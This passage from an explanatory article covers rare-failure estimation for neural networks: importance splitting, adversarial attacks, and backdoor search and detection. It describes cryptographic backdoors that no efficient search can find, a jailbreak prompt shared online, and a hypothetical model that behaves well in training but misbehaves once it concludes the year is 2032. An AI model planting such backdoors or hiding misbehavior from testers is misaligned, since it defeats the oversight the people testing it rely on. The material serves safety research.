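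Splitting doesn't need gradients, but an attacker who sees only the network's scores can estimate them. The simplest way, described in *Prior Convictions* (2018), is to change one input value slightly, record the effect on the network's error, and repeat for every other value. One gradient then takes 785 network calls for a digit and 150,529 for a photograph. Ten steps of PGD on a digit take just under 8,000 calls. The two-particle Last Particle test described earlier took about 2,560, while splitting with 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves took 6 × 10⁷ at p = 10⁻⁶. We therefore can't tell from call counts alone which search is better.

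Few studies directly compare splitting with standard attacks. The closest is the ResNet18 experiment by Tit and colleagues described earlier, in which every method except splitting gave an estimate above zero. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares PGD, which uses gradients, with the boundary attack, which uses only the network's final label. On two image models, five steps of PGD found changes that caused failures and were about 140 and 300 times smaller than those found by 1,000 steps of the boundary attack. Splitting uses more information than the boundary attack, so its gap with PGD might be smaller, but these results favor using gradients wherever they are available.

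Splitting also isn't designed to find small changes. Its moves preserve the noise distribution, so in the linear example the failing copies of the photograph are still about 388σ from the original. Averaging these copies gives a much smaller change, because the parts of the noise that don't affect the score mostly cancel. The average of 10,000 independent failing copies is about 6.3σ from the original, and it still fails if the score is linear. It may not fail on a real network, but the tester can check with one more call.

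A failed attack doesn't show that a network is safe. One network in *PRBench* had 33% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under the C&W attack. Some defenses stop gradient attacks merely by making the gradients vanish. Splitting might still find failures in such a network if the scores differ enough to rank the particles.

Measuring random failures can also expose these defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several that other researchers had already broken, and none made the network more accurate under Gaussian noise. A defense that doesn't reduce p is therefore suspect. This check isn't conclusive, because one digit classifier trained on adversarial examples became more robust to small changes without improving under noise.

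If gradients are available, it makes sense to start with several different attacks. Splitting is more useful when gradients aren't available, or when the tester wants a varied set of failures and an estimate of how common they are.

### The case for measuring random failures

If nobody is trying to cause a failure, p is often the more useful number, as Mangal and colleagues argue. Zhang and colleagues add that managing a small remaining risk is more realistic than eliminating it.

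Worst-case robustness requires a very small p. By the isoperimetric inequality, most noisy copies can be more than 10σ from any failure only if p is below 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on noisy photographs, and at σ = 0.15 it was right on 99.9% of the training images but only 77.5% of the test images. Other researchers have proved that, for certain simple distributions of images, any classifier with some ordinary errors must also have adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues caution that current classifiers may not have reached the limits set by these proofs. The proofs therefore don't show that every useful network must be as easy to attack as today's.

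Worst-case training can also reduce random failures. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise to 0.12, the ordinary ResNet18 kept its label 47% of the time, the one trained on noisy images 70%, and the one trained on adversarial examples 95%. They cautiously suggest that separate training against random noise may have little practical use, but the 11-point loss of accuracy on clean images is a strong reason to doubt this.

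Relying on p is hardest to justify when people look for failures on purpose and share what they find. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and exactly one prompt of 40 tokens gets past its safeguards. If the tester draws every token uniformly at random, p is about 10⁻¹⁸⁷, and no feasible number of random prompts would reveal it. But if one user finds the prompt and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the next day. This changes the real distribution of prompts, so the old estimate no longer applies.

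## Searching for backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a digit classifier might output 0 for any image with a certain small patch in one corner. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

An input that contains the trigger is a failing input. A splitting run can find one if the input distribution gives the trigger some probability and the score rises as more of the trigger appears.

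The usual noise test often violates the first condition. If the trigger is a white patch on a black part of the image, L∞ noise of 0.1 can never produce it. The tester could instead fill one small patch with random pixel values from the full range and leave the rest of the image unchanged. But the tester usually doesn't know where the trigger goes. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a digit image in 676 positions, so if the trigger works in only one of them, a tester who picks the position at random is 676 times less likely to produce the trigger than one who knows the position.

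### A patch that splitting can find

Suppose the tester has the right position, and the backdoor works whenever each of the nine pixels is in the correct tenth of its range. A random patch then contains the trigger with probability 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that each correct pixel raises the score by the same amount.

| Correct pixels (at least) | Probability | Share of the previous level |
|---|---|---|
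| 1 | 0.61 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.053 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.0083 | 16% |
| 5 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 11% |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2% |
| 7 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7% |
| 8 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7% |
| 9 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2% |

With 10,000 particles and one level for each correct pixel, even the last step leaves about 120 particles that contain the whole trigger. The ideal relative error is 13%. If each particle makes 100 single-pixel redraws of the patch per level, the run takes about 9 million network calls. Plain Monte Carlo needs a billion calls on average to find the trigger once, and about 6 × 10¹⁰ to match the 13% error.

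This example needs levels that are fixed in advance. With ρ = 0.1, the usual adaptive rule gets stuck at five correct pixels, because only 7.2% of the particles then have six or more. The particle ranked 1,000th still has five, so the level never rises. A real network's logits would usually break such ties.

Whether a real network responds partially to an incomplete trigger depends on how the attacker trained it. An attacker can train the network not to respond to incomplete triggers by adding images that contain them, with correct labels, to the training data.

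### A password that splitting can't find

Suppose a language model misbehaves when the prompt is one particular sequence of five tokens, and a tester draws each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. The probability of drawing that sequence is 1/50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. At a billion prompts a second, finding it would take about ten million years on average.

If the score rose with every correct token, a program that redraws one random position at a time and keeps every correct token would need only about 570,000 model calls on average. A standard splitting run would still work poorly, because only one random prompt in 10,000 has even one correct token. It would need a far larger population, or a score that also rises for tokens similar to the correct one.

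Without partial credit, a prompt with four correct tokens gets the same score as a prompt with none, so splitting does no better than plain Monte Carlo.

An attacker can make the output completely flat in this way for any neural network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a construction that divides the input values into n groups. For each group, an added circuit checks whether the number of non-negative values is odd or even, and compares the answer with a secret bit. The output changes only if all n answers match. A random input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷ for n = 2,048. The attacker, who knows the secret bits, can make any input pass by changing the signs of at most 2,049 values.

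An input with 2,047 matches gives the same output as the original network would, so no score based on the output can reflect those matches. But someone who looks inside the network can find the comparisons and count the matches. Using that count as the score makes the search easy, because changing one sign corrects any group.

### How a run gives a false all-clear

Suppose the nine-pixel backdoor doesn't raise the score when only part of its patch is matched. The pixels in the patch still affect the score in ordinary ways, perhaps because a bright patch looks like part of another digit, so the particles move toward patches that raise the score this way. If none of those patches changes the label, the levels rise in smaller and smaller steps until the running estimate drops below P_min, the probability at which the run stops and returns zero.

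With P_min = 10⁻³⁰, 10,000 particles and 100 moves per level, a run takes about 3 × 10⁷ network calls. If the ordinary changes in score are unrelated to the trigger, each call has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing it. The run then has at most about a 3% chance of finding the backdoor, even though the trigger's true probability is 10²¹ times P_min. If it misses the backdoor, it returns zero, as it always does when there is no backdoor. A tester who thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor before the run should therefore still think there is about a 9.7% chance after a result of zero.

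Ordinary mistakes can also hide the backdoor. If random patches cause ordinary errors one time in a million, the run will find those errors and return an estimate near 10⁻⁶. The trigger adds only 0.1% to that, which is too little to notice. The tester could count a patch as a failure only if it changes the labels of many images, which ordinary mistakes rarely do. This requires more network calls, and it doesn't add partial credit if the original score gave none.

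If the score is completely flat, all the particles tie. An adaptive run then continues until it reaches the maximum number of levels, and the Last Particle test passes the network, as it does whenever a run is stuck. A nearly flat score is more deceptive because tiny differences unrelated to the trigger still rank the particles, so the estimate falls tenfold at each level and the run appears to be working.

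A tester can check whether the search would miss a backdoor by planting a known one in a copy of the network. If the search finds it, then finding nothing in the original network is evidence only against backdoors whose score rises in a similar way when an input contains part of the trigger.

### Trigger recovery in practice

There seems to be no published test of splitting on a backdoored network. The nearest evidence comes from methods that try to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, they search for a small pattern that makes the network assign that label to many images. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably the trigger.

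Neural Cleanse (2019), a well-known early method, can detect only a single, small trigger that never varies, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). Later methods can recover several triggers of various shapes and sizes, although one requires the tester to know the trigger's size. Another method, Artificial Brain Stimulation, changes the activity of individual neurons, records how the output responds, and reconstructs the trigger from the results. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

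*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) describes a method, unrelated to importance splitting, that cuts the network in two and uses the activations at the cut. On ResNet18 classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, its average detection accuracy was 86.5% with the cut at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% with the cut at the last one. The proposed explanation is that a successful backdoor's features separate from ordinary ones in the last convolutional layer, while earlier layers can mix them.

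These results suggest that common backdoors leave a signal that a search can follow, so splitting might find some of them too. But a direct search fits the task better, because the tester mainly needs to know whether a trigger exists. Attackers can also design backdoors to avoid known defenses. Newer work such as *Isolate Trigger* (2025) deals with these adaptive attacks.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

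Some backdoors can't be found by any practical search. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

The backdoor uses a digital signature, a standard cryptographic tool with two keys. The secret key lets its owner compute a valid signature for any message. The public key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them produce one. The company adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the normal output if the signature is valid. To trigger the backdoor, the company replaces the signature part of an application with a valid signature.

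Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

This rules out every score that a tester could compute from queries. A splitting run is an algorithm that sends inputs to the network and processes the answers. If it could find a trigger in a reasonable time, whatever its score, levels or moves, the same program could forge signatures. Knowing the weights, and therefore the gradients, doesn't help, because the checker contains only the public key.

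Here, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. An attacker who used a short key or a broken signature scheme would lose the protection. But a secure scheme needn't take up much of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checkers fit into a network of only four layers, which can run alongside the original layers.

The result leaves open whether a tester can detect that the network has a backdoor without finding the trigger. Someone who reads the weights may well recognize a signature checker, which a loan classifier wouldn't normally contain. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this, and also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a reader of the weights. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers that set the first layer. No efficient algorithm can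 tell the resulting network from a clean one, given standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. These constructions apply to two kinds of network with one hidden layer, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that they don't cover deep learning models in general.

A company can also defend against a backdoor without detecting it. Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier, neutralizes any trigger that changes the input by much less than the added noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

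### Recognizing a trigger when it appears

Detecting a trigger while the network is in use is easier than finding it in advance, because the attacker has to supply the trigger as an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker chooses a normal function and an input distribution, and the game then draws a random input to be the trigger. The attacker modifies the function so that its output changes on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the modified function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

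With unlimited computation, the defender almost always wins if ε is small enough compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. A defender with realistic computation can't reliably win against general circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient method recognizes the trigger, even given the trigger itself and the full description of the circuit. This result also depends on cryptographic assumptions.

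A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The defender counts these questions and flags the input if the number is large. Suppose the inputs are random bits and each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints. The chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. If the backdoor changes the answer on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs, the normal and backdoored trees together must use at least 60 questions on the trigger. With fewer questions, the inputs that match the trigger on all of them would make up more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total, and the backdoor would change the answer on every one. If the trigger is a random input, the normal tree almost certainly uses fewer than 30 questions on it, in which case the backdoored tree must use more than 30.

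This defense works by examining the mechanism that produces the answer and needs no other inputs, but it is hard to extend to more complicated systems. Looking for internal signals that are rare on normal inputs can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor that works on only one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs. At each internal gate, every possible pattern of incoming signals occurs at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate.

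### Estimating the probability without finding the trigger

The Alignment Research Center, where much of this work took place, wants to go further and calculate the probability of a failure from the network's internals, without finding a single failing input. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a disaster requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of disaster is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation needs only the features and their individual rates, while a splitting run would have to produce an input with all 20 active, which may be impossible in practice.

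A main concern is an AI system that behaves well in training but misbehaves when it detects that training is over. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect mistakes, such as the wrong president. Hilton suggests randomizing the details the tester doesn't know, so that at least some combinations would be convincing. If three neurons check three details, an estimator that uses the weights could detect that activating all three leads to disaster, even if no tested prompt activates them all. The number of active neurons would also make a good score for splitting, but the particles would still have to reach a convincing prompt.

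Results so far fall well short of this ambition. Methods of this kind did worse than importance sampling in the benchmark by Wu and Hilton described earlier. One approach models the distribution of activations at each layer using only its model of the previous layer's distribution. The Alignment Research Center itself considers this approach fundamentally flawed. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks that the answers agree. They always agree, but a method that discards how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of agreement as one half.

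Every method is also limited in what it can calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 conditions, each of which a random input meets seven times in eight. If the conditions are independent, the probability of misbehavior is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If they share variables, the true probability could be zero, and calculating it accurately is believed to be infeasible in general. The estimate that assumes independence is still reasonable for a randomly chosen formula, but it can be badly wrong if an attacker chose the formula because it has a secret solution.

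Hilton allows the estimator to receive "advice" about a network's hidden structure, since nobody can always tell efficiently whether a network has a backdoor. For the loan classifier, the advice might be the location of the signature checker. The estimator could then work out how often a random input would pass the check, without forging a signature. Hilton conjectures that, with suitable advice, a method that reasons from the network's internals can match any estimate from random sampling.

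The strongest result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the input distribution and calculate the approximate mean, covariances and some higher-order terms of the activations layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, they estimated the probability that an output neuron exceeds a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, the relative error was under 30% at probabilities near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 6 million samples for the same error. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to just above 2 × 10⁻⁸.

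This advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and the most detailed version of the method did worse than plain sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. More importantly, a network with random weights is untrained and contains no backdoor. Wu and colleagues say that trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary remain open problems, and that solving them will probably require access to the training history or to the adversary's selection process. Customers who buy a finished network usually lack the training history that its developer has.

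### Doubts about the approach

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, in a sequence of posts that the center itself has publicized. Matolcsi thinks useful estimates of this kind may be impossible. Suppose someone gives a chatbot ten random words and wants to know how often a long reply ends with a death threat. So many unlikely paths lead to that ending that Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities.

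A second objection applies even if the estimates are accurate. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number, which nobody can calculate today but which the model could check by multiplication. If the tester's distribution contains random guesses at a factor, the probability of sampling the trigger is about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small to distinguish from the probability of all the other ways the model might fail. In its post on tail risk, the center concedes that if testers can't produce such an input, they can't determine whether the model would fail on it. The center proposes building the model's information about future inputs into the estimate, but it has no working method for doing so.

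In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another post in the sequence, a researcher at the center counts this among the most serious objections and agrees that the goal is daunting, but thinks it is still promising. According to a 2026 reply, the plan has become much more concrete. The center now hopes to learn, during training, a single explanation roughly as big as the network itself that would help answer most questions about the network's behavior. A very specific question may still need extra advice about as long as the question, and whether one particular secret trigger exists could easily be such a question.

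Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the center, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that its plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he says, there is a good chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.
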